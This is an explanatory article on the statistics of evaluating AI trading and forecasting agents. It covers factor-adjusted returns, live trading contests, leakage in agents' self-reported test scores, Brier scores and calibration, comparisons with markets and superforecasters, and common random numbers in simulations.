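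| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

Every agent gained from the market and from its investment styles, but only Opus 4.7 had a selection score even slightly above zero. GPT-5.5 ranked second by return but sixth by selection score.

Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores. If the agents' unexplained returns were as noisy as those in Wang's runs, the standard error over the whole period would be about 11 points, and larger for agents that kept less cash than Wang's did. So the top six selection scores, from 0.2 down to −14.9, are hard to tell from zero or from each other. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the two lowest scores, −61.9 and −77.8. The four agents with the worst selection also had by far the highest turnover, which suggests that frequent trading contributed to their low scores.

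The two studies used different markets, models and regressions, but both found that exposure to the market and to broad investment styles explains most of the agents' returns. Neither found a model with convincing skill at picking stocks, and the larger models in the Chinese test did no better at it than Wang's smaller ones.

A significant alpha would not have proved skill either. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarises a backtest by Steven Edwards, who asked a model to choose stocks in the role of 100 different investors. The test covered only dates after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the results. The combined portfolio had a significant alpha of 9.65% a year after adjusting for the usual factors and momentum. But the imaginary investors mostly chose the same very large technology companies, whose shares happened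 to rise sharply during the test. The standard factors don't fully account for such a shared bet, just as they wouldn't for a group of funds that all owned oil shares.

### Agents that grade their own work

Agents can now build a prediction model from raw data, test it and report how good it is. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) checked such reports against private data from later years. They gave agents past data on futures (contracts to trade something at a later date), with names and dates hidden, and asked them to predict which contracts would do best over the next 20 trading days. The score, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome, was typically around 0.11.

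In 26 of the 28 runs that tested models on randomly chosen days, the reported score was more than 0.2 above the score on the private data. This happened because the outcomes for neighbouring days overlap. The 20-day outcomes that start on a Tuesday and the following Wednesday share 19 days, so training on the first gives a model most of the information in the second. In the 115 runs that tested models on days in their original order, reported scores were typically accurate, with a median gap of −0.009. Some agents noticed the overlap and kept neighbouring days apart without being told to.

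A correctly ordered test can still mislead if it covers only one period. In the practice period before the four private years, 96% of the runs had a negative score, but 98% had a positive score in every one of the four private years. An evaluator who had only the practice period would have rejected almost every model. Repeated runs also varied a lot. On seven of the ten prompts, the choice of language model explained less than half of the variation in scores.

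### What published studies leave out

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies published between 2022 and 2026 and checked each for six things: the timing of information, the model's possible memory of the period, the choice of assets, trading costs, the selection of settings, and results from more than one kind of market. No study fully documented any of the first five, and only four gave separate results for at least two market periods. Of ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more. The reviewers chose the studies to cover the main designs, so these shares may not hold for the whole field, and a gap in reporting doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

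None of the studies applied a correction for multiple trials, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio. FinMem, which introduced an early trading agent, chose the agent's attitude to risk by checking which setting earned the most during the test itself. It also repeated its runs five times and reported a significance test, but neither step corrects for that choice.

Repeated runs can even make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues give the example of a developer who combines four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times. If all 12 are equally good and runs vary as much as they did in Wang's benchmark, the combination with the best average will look about 3 points better than it really is. If the developer instead publishes the best of the 60 runs, the combination used in that run will look about 11 points better than it really is.

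Hindsight also affects which assets a study includes. CryptoTrade tested an agent on cryptocurrencies in 2023 but justified its choice of coins by their market values in June 2024. Costs can matter as much. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce TradingAgents, a system of cooperating AI agents, in which costs reduced the yearly Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. By the sample-size formula, detecting the higher ratio would take 33 years, and detecting the lower one would take about 128.

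*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) corrects for the number of strategies tried. Two leading models searched for strategies among 453 US stocks and 39 exchange-traded funds, with up to 100 candidates per search and five repeated runs. After realistic costs, none of the models' strategies passed the evaluation, but simple passive portfolios did. A strict test can miss real skill, but the passive portfolios' success shows that this one can detect a reliable return.

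Even a careful replay may not identify the agent that will perform best in the future. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) froze four trading agents in July 2026, ranked them on past prices, and then ranked them again in nine simulated future markets. The old and new rankings had an average correlation of −0.42, and the agent that came first on past prices had a median rank of fourth out of four in the simulations. Four agents are too few to conclude that doing well on past prices predicts doing badly later, and real future markets may not resemble the simulated ones.

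## AI agents trading live with real or paper money

An agent tested on past market data can learn what happened next, either because its model remembers the period from training or because the test shows it a headline too early. Live trading prevents both leaks because nobody knows tomorrow's prices when the agent places its orders. It also prevents the organisers from picking assets they already know went on to do well.

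A live trading day can't be rerun, so a contest has to run every version of an agent from the first day. Most contests run a single copy of each model. Extra copies would all face the same prices, so the evaluator has to wait for new trading days to get another sample of market conditions.

Some contests use real money, while others use paper money, in which a program records imaginary trades at live prices. Paper trading tends to overstate how well an agent would do with real money. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction Arena* that their real orders often failed because nobody would take the other side, while paper orders always went through.

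### Six contests

The research firm Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, probably the best-known contest. Its first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each started with $10,000 of real money and traded six cryptocurrencies, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. They used contracts that allowed positions up to 20 times their stake. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won with a gain of 22.3%. DeepSeek also made a profit, while all four US models lost money, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

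Reports of those losses differ. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives losses of 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62.7% for GPT-5. The final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* work out to losses of 42.0% and 58.7%.

In Season 1.5, which ran from 20 November to early December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares. Each model had four accounts with different rules, such as strict loss limits or a live view of its rivals' results. Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of their $320,000. Season 2 had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina.

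Four other contests followed a similar plan:

- Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, gave 21 models paper accounts in 15 US shares, and separate accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.
- Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, launched Agent Market Arena, which combines four agent designs with five language models. Each combination makes one decision a day about each of two shares and two cryptocurrencies.
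- Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Trader*, tested six models on US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies.
- The University of Hong Kong had ten models trade mainly currencies, starting with $100,000 each, and published six weeks of results in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026).

In Prediction Arena, six models traded with $10,000 each of real money on Kalshi, another prediction market, and later on Polymarket as well.

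| Contest and market | Dates | Agents | Benchmark return | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena season 1, crypto | 17 days from 18 Oct 2025 | 6 | none | +22.3% | −62.7% |
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 18 Aug–24 Oct 2025 | 21 | none | +6.3% | +1.8% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 18 Aug–24 Oct 2025 | 21 | none | +20.5% | −57.6% |
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla | 1 Aug–30 Sep 2025 | 20 | +46.9% | +40.8% | −38.7% |
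| AI-Trader, US shares | 1 Oct–7 Nov 2025 | 6 | +1.9% | +9.6% | −0.1% |
| AI-Trader, Chinese shares | 1 Oct–7 Nov 2025 | 6 | +1.7% | +1.3% | −3.9% |
| AI-Trader, crypto | 1–14 Nov 2025 | 6 | −14.3% | −12.2% | −18.6% |
| Hong Kong, mainly currencies | six weeks from Apr 2026 | 10 | none | +9.9% | −15.1% |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 12 Jan–9 Mar 2026 | 6 | none | −16.0% | −30.8% |

On a prediction market, an agent that trades at fair prices should break even before costs, so zero is a natural benchmark. The benchmark matters a great deal for shares and cryptocurrencies, but only two of the contests give one. Qian and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that LLM agents consistently beat buying and holding. All 20 combinations of agent design and model made less on Tesla than holding the shares would have, and only one agent design beat holding on the cryptocurrency Ethereum.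 That design produced identical returns under all five models, so these count as one result.

Even a large lead over a benchmark may be poor evidence of a language model's skill. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper-money account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account took so much more risk that its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's. It also ran on fixed fallback rules throughout, so no language model made its decisions.

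### Do the same models keep winning?

Alpha Arena's winner changed between seasons, from Qwen3-Max to Grok 4.20. The best reported account in Season 1.5, a Grok 4.20 account that could see its rivals' results, gained 34.6%. Luck could explain that gain. Six of the 32 accounts made money. If returns roughly followed a normal curve centered on −33%, their standard deviation was about 38 points, and the best of 32 such accounts would gain roughly 45% by chance.

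Grok's average return of 12.1% over its four accounts is harder to attribute to luck. If all the accounts were independent, the best of eight equally skilled models would do that well only about 6% of the time. But the four accounts ran the same model in the same weeks, so their returns may have been correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance would be 28%.

Qwen3-Max, which won Alpha Arena's first season, also competed in AI-Trader over partly the same weeks. It came fifth of six in US shares, last in Chinese shares and fifth in cryptocurrencies. In LiveTradeBench, GPT-4.1 had the highest return in shares but lost 33.7% on Polymarket, and the 21 models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. In Hong Kong, a newer Qwen model won, but a later version of DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena's first season, came last.

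AI-Trader's own results are more consistent. The six models finished in the same order in cryptocurrencies as in US shares, except that the top two, MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek v3.1, swapped places. Two random rankings would agree this closely less than 1% of the time. This is the best evidence in any of these contests that some models were better than others, although Fan and colleagues stress how badly strategies transferred between markets. The evidence comes from only six models over a few weeks, and the two test periods overlapped by a week.

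Zhang and colleagues split Prediction Arena into two phases and report that the two worst models in the first phase were still at the bottom at the end. But the models' final returns include the first phase. Dividing out the first-phase returns gives the returns for the second phase alone.

| Model | Kalshi return, 12 Jan–14 Feb | Kalshi return, 15 Feb–9 Mar |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16% |
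| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5% |

The two worst models of the first phase lost the least in the second. With only six models, this reversal could easily be chance, and a model that has done badly may hold fewer positions afterwards. But there is no sign that the early leaders had lasting skill.

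Several of these studies conclude that a model's general ability doesn't carry over to trading. Yu and colleagues compared models' returns with their scores on LMArena, a ranking of chatbots by users' votes, and found a rank correlation of 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. With 21 models, neither correlation is statistically significant.

Short contests would give weak correlations even if ability carried over from one market to another. If luck accounts for 90% of the variance in each of two rankings, the rankings would have a correlation of only 0.1 even if both markets rewarded exactly the same skill. The weak correlations may therefore arise because a few weeks of trading provide little evidence about any model's skill.

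### Testing one winner

GPT-4.1 gained 6.25% in US shares over 50 trading days, with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.64. That ratio would be very high if it lasted, but 50 trading days are only a fifth of a year, so the t-statistic is 2.64 × √(50/252), or about 1.2. This is below the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the t-statistic only compares the agent with a safe asset. All 21 agents made money, 3.6% on average, so much of GPT-4.1's gain probably came from owning shares at a good time.

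If the evaluator could remove the market's effect, an agent with an excellent information ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of √(50/252), or about 0.45, after 50 trading days. It would pass a one-sided test 12% of the time, compared with 5% for an agent with no skill. An agent would need an information ratio of about 5.6 to have an 80% chance of passing.

Having 21 agents doesn't help much, because they could hold only cash and the same 15 stocks, and couldn't bet on prices falling. On 10 October, when most of the stocks dropped sharply, every agent lost money.

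The published results show roughly how strong this link was. A typical agent's returns had a yearly standard deviation of about 10.5%, so luck would typically move a 50-day return by about 4.7 points. Yet the standard deviation across the 21 agents' returns was only 1.3 points. For equally skilled agents, this implies a correlation of about 1 − (1.3/4.7)², or 0.92. If the agents differed in skill, the correlation must have been higher, since those differences would have added to the spread. With a correlation of 0.92, 21 agents provide about as much evidence on whether language models in general can pick shares as 1.1 independent agents would.

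The correlation helps rank the agents, as it does when two versions of one agent run side by side. GPT-4.1 finished 2.6 points above the group's average, or about 2 standard deviations. But the best of 21 equally skilled agents would finish 1.9 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. GPT-4.1 may still have been better than the others, but finishing first is very weak evidence of that.

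In another test, Yu and colleagues applied each agent's decisions several days late. If the agents were responding usefully to news, delay should reduce their returns. On Polymarket, long delays reduced returns by about 2% on average. In shares, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03%. They conclude that the agents weren't guessing at random. But the 21 agents all traded the same contracts over the same 50 days, so the Polymarket result is closer to one observation than to 21.

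Jim Moran, who writes about these contests, says most are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2026), and the arithmetic supports his view.

### Two fleets and a 41% win rate

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of agents that their laboratory had deployed for its users. In the first, 3,505 agents traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) with users' real money for 21 days from late February 2026. The second, with about 100 agents active at a time, traded contracts on cryptocurrencies and other assets from June to August, mostly with paper money. Neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices.

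The study also compares the second fleet with ordinary traders on the same exchange. The agents made a profit on 41% of their round trips (opening a position and later closing it), compared with 50% for the ordinary traders. These figures cover only the four days up to 15 August, out of a record of about six months, and are based on 353 round trips by agents and 16,009 by the other traders.

Positions opened on the same day share the same market moves, so round trips are not independent. Treating them as independent gives the nine-point gap a standard error of about 2.6 points and a t-statistic of about 3.4. Barton and colleagues found that intervals calculated from single positions were about 2.5 times too narrow in their data. Widening the standard error by that factor reduces the t-statistic to about 1.4 and gives a 95% interval from 22 points worse to 4 points better. Even this interval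 is probably too narrow, because four days are too few to estimate how much results vary from day to day.

The agents also bet on rising prices in about 78% of their trades, compared with 60% for the other traders. Suppose that in a falling market, 30% of bets on a rise and 80% of bets on a fall make money, regardless of who places them. The agents would then win 0.78 × 30% + 0.22 × 80% = 41% of the time, and the other traders 50%. Four days of falling prices could therefore produce the whole gap even if the two groups were equally skilled.

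A win rate also leaves out the size of the wins and losses. A trader with no skill might close every position once it has gained 4% or lost 2%. If prices move at random, it will win only a third of the time but break even before costs. In Prediction Arena, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket and lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. A win rate means little without the prices paid, because a contract that costs 10 cents and pays $1 should win about 10% of the time.

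Barton and colleagues have better evidence than the win rate. They found almost no correlation (0.018) between agents' rankings in one period and the next. Agents with identical prompt templates ended up about $3,500 apart. When the researchers grouped agents by strategy, prompt template or starting date, no group's gain was clearly above zero after they accounted for agents trading on the same days. They had earlier claimed that two groups were the only profitable ones, but withdrew both claims after checking which days those groups had traded on.

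Like the replays, this record is much more informative about behaviour than about profit. The agents typically took positions five times their stake in both calm and turbulent markets. Losses forced only 0.7% of positions to close in the calmest sixth of cases, but 4.3% in the most turbulent sixth. Most positions were on paper, and the simulator closed losing ones later than the real exchange would have. The trading screen also influenced what agents bought. It listed the three assets with the largest gains, and agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list.

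### Why losses can be easier to establish

Trading fees appear on the account statement, so nobody has to estimate them from noisy results. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues reported in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) that every swap in the first fleet cost 2.3%. At that rate, an agent that moved its whole account into a token and back into cash ten times would lose 37% if prices stayed flat. Fees on roughly $20 million of trading came to about $460,000. This total is reliable even though the agents' choices were far from independent, with 1,544 of them buying the same token within an hour on 1 March.

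Fees also add up faster than luck. Suppose an agent with no skill stakes the same amount on each trade, its results have a standard deviation of 2% of the stake, and each trade costs 0.2% of the stake. After 100 independent trades, the total cost and the typical effect of luck are both 20% of one stake. After 900 trades, the total cost is 180% and the typical effect of luck is 60%, so the agent's losses have an expected t-statistic of −3. An average gain of 0.2% per trade after costs would be just as easy to detect, but every agent pays costs and few have an edge that large.

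Up to late July, the second fleet lost $217,000 with fees at a standard rate, and would have lost $148,000 without them. Fees certainly caused about a third of the loss. The rest came from the trades and could include bad luck, since the agents all traded on the same prices for only seven weeks. The simulation otherwise favored the agents by charging nothing for holding positions overnight and filling every order at the current price.

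All six models in Prediction Arena lost money on Kalshi, where trading is expensive. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents, so an agent that buys at 50 cents may be able to sell at only 48. But these costs don't explain the ranking, since Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades (129) and lost the most, while Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 and lost less. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Foresight Arena* that trading profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting accuracy. A model could therefore estimate the probabilities well and still lose money.

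## Judging forecasts by their stated probabilities

An agent that buys a contract on a prediction market for 50 cents reveals only that it thinks the event is more likely than not. Suppose two agents each buy the same 100 contracts at that price. Each contract pays $1 if its event happens, and 55 of the events happen, so both agents make $5. One agent thought each event had a 55% chance, which was about right, and the other thought each had a 95% chance. An evaluator who had asked for their probabilities could easily tell them apart. Scoring the probabilities also keeps stake size, timing and trading costs out of the result.

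### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. Of the two agents above, the first scores 0.2475 and the second 0.4075.

An agent can't improve its expected score by misstating its belief. If it believes that the chance is q but states p, the score it expects is

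q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Many scores that look reasonable lack it. For example, if the score is the distance between p and x, where lower is better, an agent that believes 70% expects a score of 0.42 if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%, so it does better by exaggerating.

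Proper scores differ in how they treat small probabilities. If an event has a 5% chance, forecasting 1% instead of 5% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016, but an insurer that set its premiums by the 1% forecast would collect, on average, a fifth of what it paid out. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome and penalises confident errors much more heavily.

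### Uncertainty, calibration and resolution

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. The evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with what happened:

score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the share of all the events that happened, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each group of forecasts and the share of events in that group that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and o, so it measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones.

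In the table, four forecasters answer the same 100 questions. The correct answer to 50 of them is yes, so uncertainty is 0.25. B, C and D each put half the questions in a high group and half in a low one.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Share that happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
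| C | 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| D | 80% and 20% | 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

C separates the questions as well as B does, but it is so overconfident that it scores no better than A, which doesn't separate them at all. A developer could correct C's overconfidence by replacing every 90% with 70% and every 10% with 30%. No adjustment that simple would raise B's resolution to D's.

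Small groups of forecasts make calibration look worse than it is. With 350 forecasts spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still show a calibration error of about 0.005, because the share of predicted events that happen in each group varies by chance.

### Beating the market price

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy, so here too, measuring skill requires a benchmark. For events that people bet on, the market price is an obvious and demanding benchmark. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some important areas.

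Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built their benchmark, Foresight Arena, on this comparison. Agents submit sealed forecasts on questions from Polymarket, so they can't copy each other or change their answers later. If b is the market price at the deadline, an agent's score on one question is

(b − x)² − (p − x)².

Suppose the price is 0.60 and the agent forecasts 0.80. The agent scores 0.12 if the event happens and -0.28 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 0.80, its average score is 0.04, which is the square of the difference between its forecast and the price. In general, the agent's average score is positive only when the true chance is closer to its forecast than to the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the average of this score the Alpha Score, which is different from a fund's alpha.

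Multiplying out the squares makes the noise easy to calculate. The x² terms cancel and leave b² − p² + 2x(p − b), in which only x is random. Since x has a variance of q(1 − q), the variance of the score is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

An agent that repeats the market price always scores zero, so even many such forecasts provide no evidence about its skill. Forecasts further from the market price can score higher, but their scores are also noisier.

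### How many questions

Putting this variance into the usual formula, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, gives

n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / edge².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that events have close to even odds and that the agent's probability typically differs from the market's by 0.15. Under these assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

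The table keeps the agent's forecast 0.15 from the market price for every edge, so it omits an important case, the careful agent that stays closer to the price. An agent that is 0.15 from the price and exactly right has an edge of 0.0225. If its edge is only 0.01, the true chance is about 0.11 from the price and the agent has overshot. The small edges in the table therefore belong to agents that move in the right direction but too far. A careful agent that is 0.05 from the price and exactly right has an edge of 0.0025.

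| Distance from the market | Edge | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15, exactly right | 0.0225 | 275 |
| 0.15, overshooting slightly | 0.02 | 350 |
| 0.15, overshooting more | 0.01 | 1,400 |
| 0.05, exactly right | 0.0025 | 2,500 |
| 0.02, exactly right | 0.0004 | 15,500 |

The careful agent has the same edge as the bettor with a 55% chance at even odds, who needed only about 620 bets, but showing that its score is positive takes four times as many questions. If the price is 50% and the agent says 55%, its score averages zero when the true chance is 52.5%. The evaluator therefore has to distinguish 55% from 52.5%, which is half the gap between 55% and 50%. An evaluator who wants to know only whether the agent has some information that the market lacks can test its forecasts against 50% and stop at about 620 questions.

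Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also publish a simulated leaderboard. It uses names such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as labels for invented forecasters, so its scores don't measure any real model. The simulation does illustrate the sample-size problem, because the three agents that had real information finished 350 questions with edges of 0.003 to 0.005, none of them statistically significant.

### The same questions for everyone

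A forecaster that knows the exact chance of every event will get an average Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events that are 95% likely. Two equally skilled forecasters can therefore get very different scores if they answer different questions.

Using the same questions also removes much of the noise, because a surprising event worsens both forecasters' scores. In the simulation, the leading agent's Brier score had a standard error of 0.0099, but the difference between its score and the market's on the same questions had a standard error of only 0.0036. If the agent and the market had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.014, and the evaluator would have needed about 15 times as many questions to match the paired comparison's precision.

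Scoring forecasters on the same questions doesn't help separate skill from luck when the events have a common cause. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares Superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the election. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and Good Judgment sells their forecasts. They scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better), counting the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win.

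That lead comes entirely from Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina. In all five, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. They may have judged each state better, or they may have made one correct judgment about the national mood. If the score differences had a correlation of 0.3 between races, the 16 races would provide about as much evidence as three independent questions. The same lead would be stronger evidence of skill if the superforecasters had leaned towards Democrats in some states and Republicans in others, because a national swing would then have helped them in some races and hurt them in the rest.

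### AI forecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on their forecasts of future events and compares them with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and the other half ask about published data series, such as economic statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update from the institute, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

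By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a test of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test found no statistically significant difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but it did not show that they were equally accurate. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the data-series questions alone.

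The human forecasts date from July 2024, so these newer AI systems have not answered the same questions as the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison for this reason, and the institute warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although none of their forecasts had changed, because the index is rescaled as harder questions enter the pool.

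Dominus also measured each entry against the market price, which partly adjusts for differences in question difficulty. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). The superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) on 57 questions. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore about 0.005, with an interval from roughly −0.02 to +0.03.

Most AI systems forecast worse than the market. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly below the market price even after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, and none scored significantly above it. Some of the 442 may have scored lower only because their information was old. The benchmark gives forecasters the price from ten days before the deadline but compares their scores with that of the price at the deadline, so an entry that copied the older price would score about 0.008 lower. But three-quarters of the entries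 on the leaderboard did no better than copying the older price.

Cassi and the superforecasters pass only if each is tested alone. Dominus defends testing them this way on the grounds that other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi. Cassi drew attention by leading the table on much of the same record, so any luck that helped it lead also helps it in the later test.

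Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner comparison called FutureEval, in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) explains in *FutureEval Spring Results* that Metaculus picks the ten best bots on one set of questions and tests them as a team on another, so luck in the selection doesn't carry over. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The bots scored −1.25, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower in relative terms, such as 69% instead of 70%.

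| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last row comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and its interval is inferred from the reported p-value of 0.935. The improvement since mid-2025 is about four standard errors, far too large to be luck, but the change between spring and summer is small enough to be luck. The summer score is closer to zero, but its interval is nearly twice as wide, so it is weaker evidence of a tie than the spring score.

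In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. Counting wins alone would put them significantly ahead, with a t-statistic of about 2.8. But the bots won by larger margins, and the average difference was too small to show which team was better.

These results concern the best AI systems working together. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, and four professionals outscored every individual bot. But individual AI agents are doing well in open contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in late August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these agents.

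Short live tests can't settle whether a system forecasts better than the market. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test of AIA Forecaster on 64 markets in August 2025. The system's developers admitted that the test was too small to distinguish its performance from the market's. By the formula above, if forecasts differ from the price by 0.15, the smallest edge a test with 64 questions can reliably detect is about 0.047, twice what Cassi's system has shown.

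### From forecasts to decisions

An agent can forecast well and still lose money by staking too much. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 even-money bets a 55% chance of winning, and it wins 55 of them. It finishes with 65% more than it started with if it stakes 10% of its account each time, but loses 99% of its money if it stakes 40%. Its Brier score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who cares about profit has to examine the stakes as well.

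Most decisions don't come with a stated probability. An agent that reorders stock for a shop or picks one share over another has only implied a judgement about the future. The evaluator can ask for a probability, but the agent may give one that had little to do with its choice.

Choosing between actions also depends on conditional forecasts, such as how much a shop will sell if it cuts its prices and how much if it doesn't. The shop can do only one of these, so the evaluator can score only one of the forecasts. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

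## Removing luck from games and simulations

In a simulated shop, an evaluator can run the same month with the same customers at two different prices and compare the results, which isn't possible in a real shop. Card players can do something similar by replaying a deck in the same order. An evaluator who knows the odds can go further and subtract an estimate of the luck from each result.

### The same luck for every agent

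In duplicate bridge, every table plays the same deals, and the organisers compare each pair's scores with those of the other pairs that held the same cards. A pair that holds poor cards all evening can still win if it loses fewer points with them than the other pairs did.

Two poker agents can play each deck twice, swapping seats in between. Suppose agent X gets aces against Y's kings and wins 40 chips. After the swap, Y gets the aces and wins 35. X finishes only 5 chips ahead, so most of the 40 came from the cards. The evaluator can clear the agents' memory between the deals so that neither recognises the cards.

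In simulations, this method is called common random numbers. Let A and B be two agents' results, with averages a and b. The squared distance of the gap A − B from its own average is

((A − a) − (B − b))² = (A − a)² + (B − b)² − 2(A − a)(B − b).

Averaging each term gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the agents tend to do well in the same months, and zero when they face separate draws. In the example below, two agents run the same simulated shop, and the four kinds of month are equally likely.

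| Month | Profit of A ($) | Profit of B ($) | Gap ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 200 | −50 | 250 |
| Ordinary | 500 | 550 | −50 |
| Busy | 900 | 950 | −50 |
| Very busy | 1,200 | 950 | 250 |
| Average | 700 | 600 | 100 |

The variances are 145,000 for A and 167,500 for B, and the covariance is 145,000. When both agents face the same months, the variance of the gap is 145,000 + 167,500 − 290,000 = 22,500, so its standard deviation is $150. When they face separate months, the variance is 145,000 + 167,500 = 312,500, and the standard deviation is $559. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting A's lead takes about 14 shared months, or about 193 separate months for each agent.

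### When the agents' paths diverge

Shared draws help only while the agents are in similar situations. If one poker agent folds early and another plays on with the same cards, the last card on the table affects only the second agent's result. In a simulated shop, a rush of customers helps an agent with full shelves but not one that has sold out. The noise reduction shrinks to zero as the covariance between the agents' results falls to zero. If the covariance is negative, the comparison is noisier than with separate draws.

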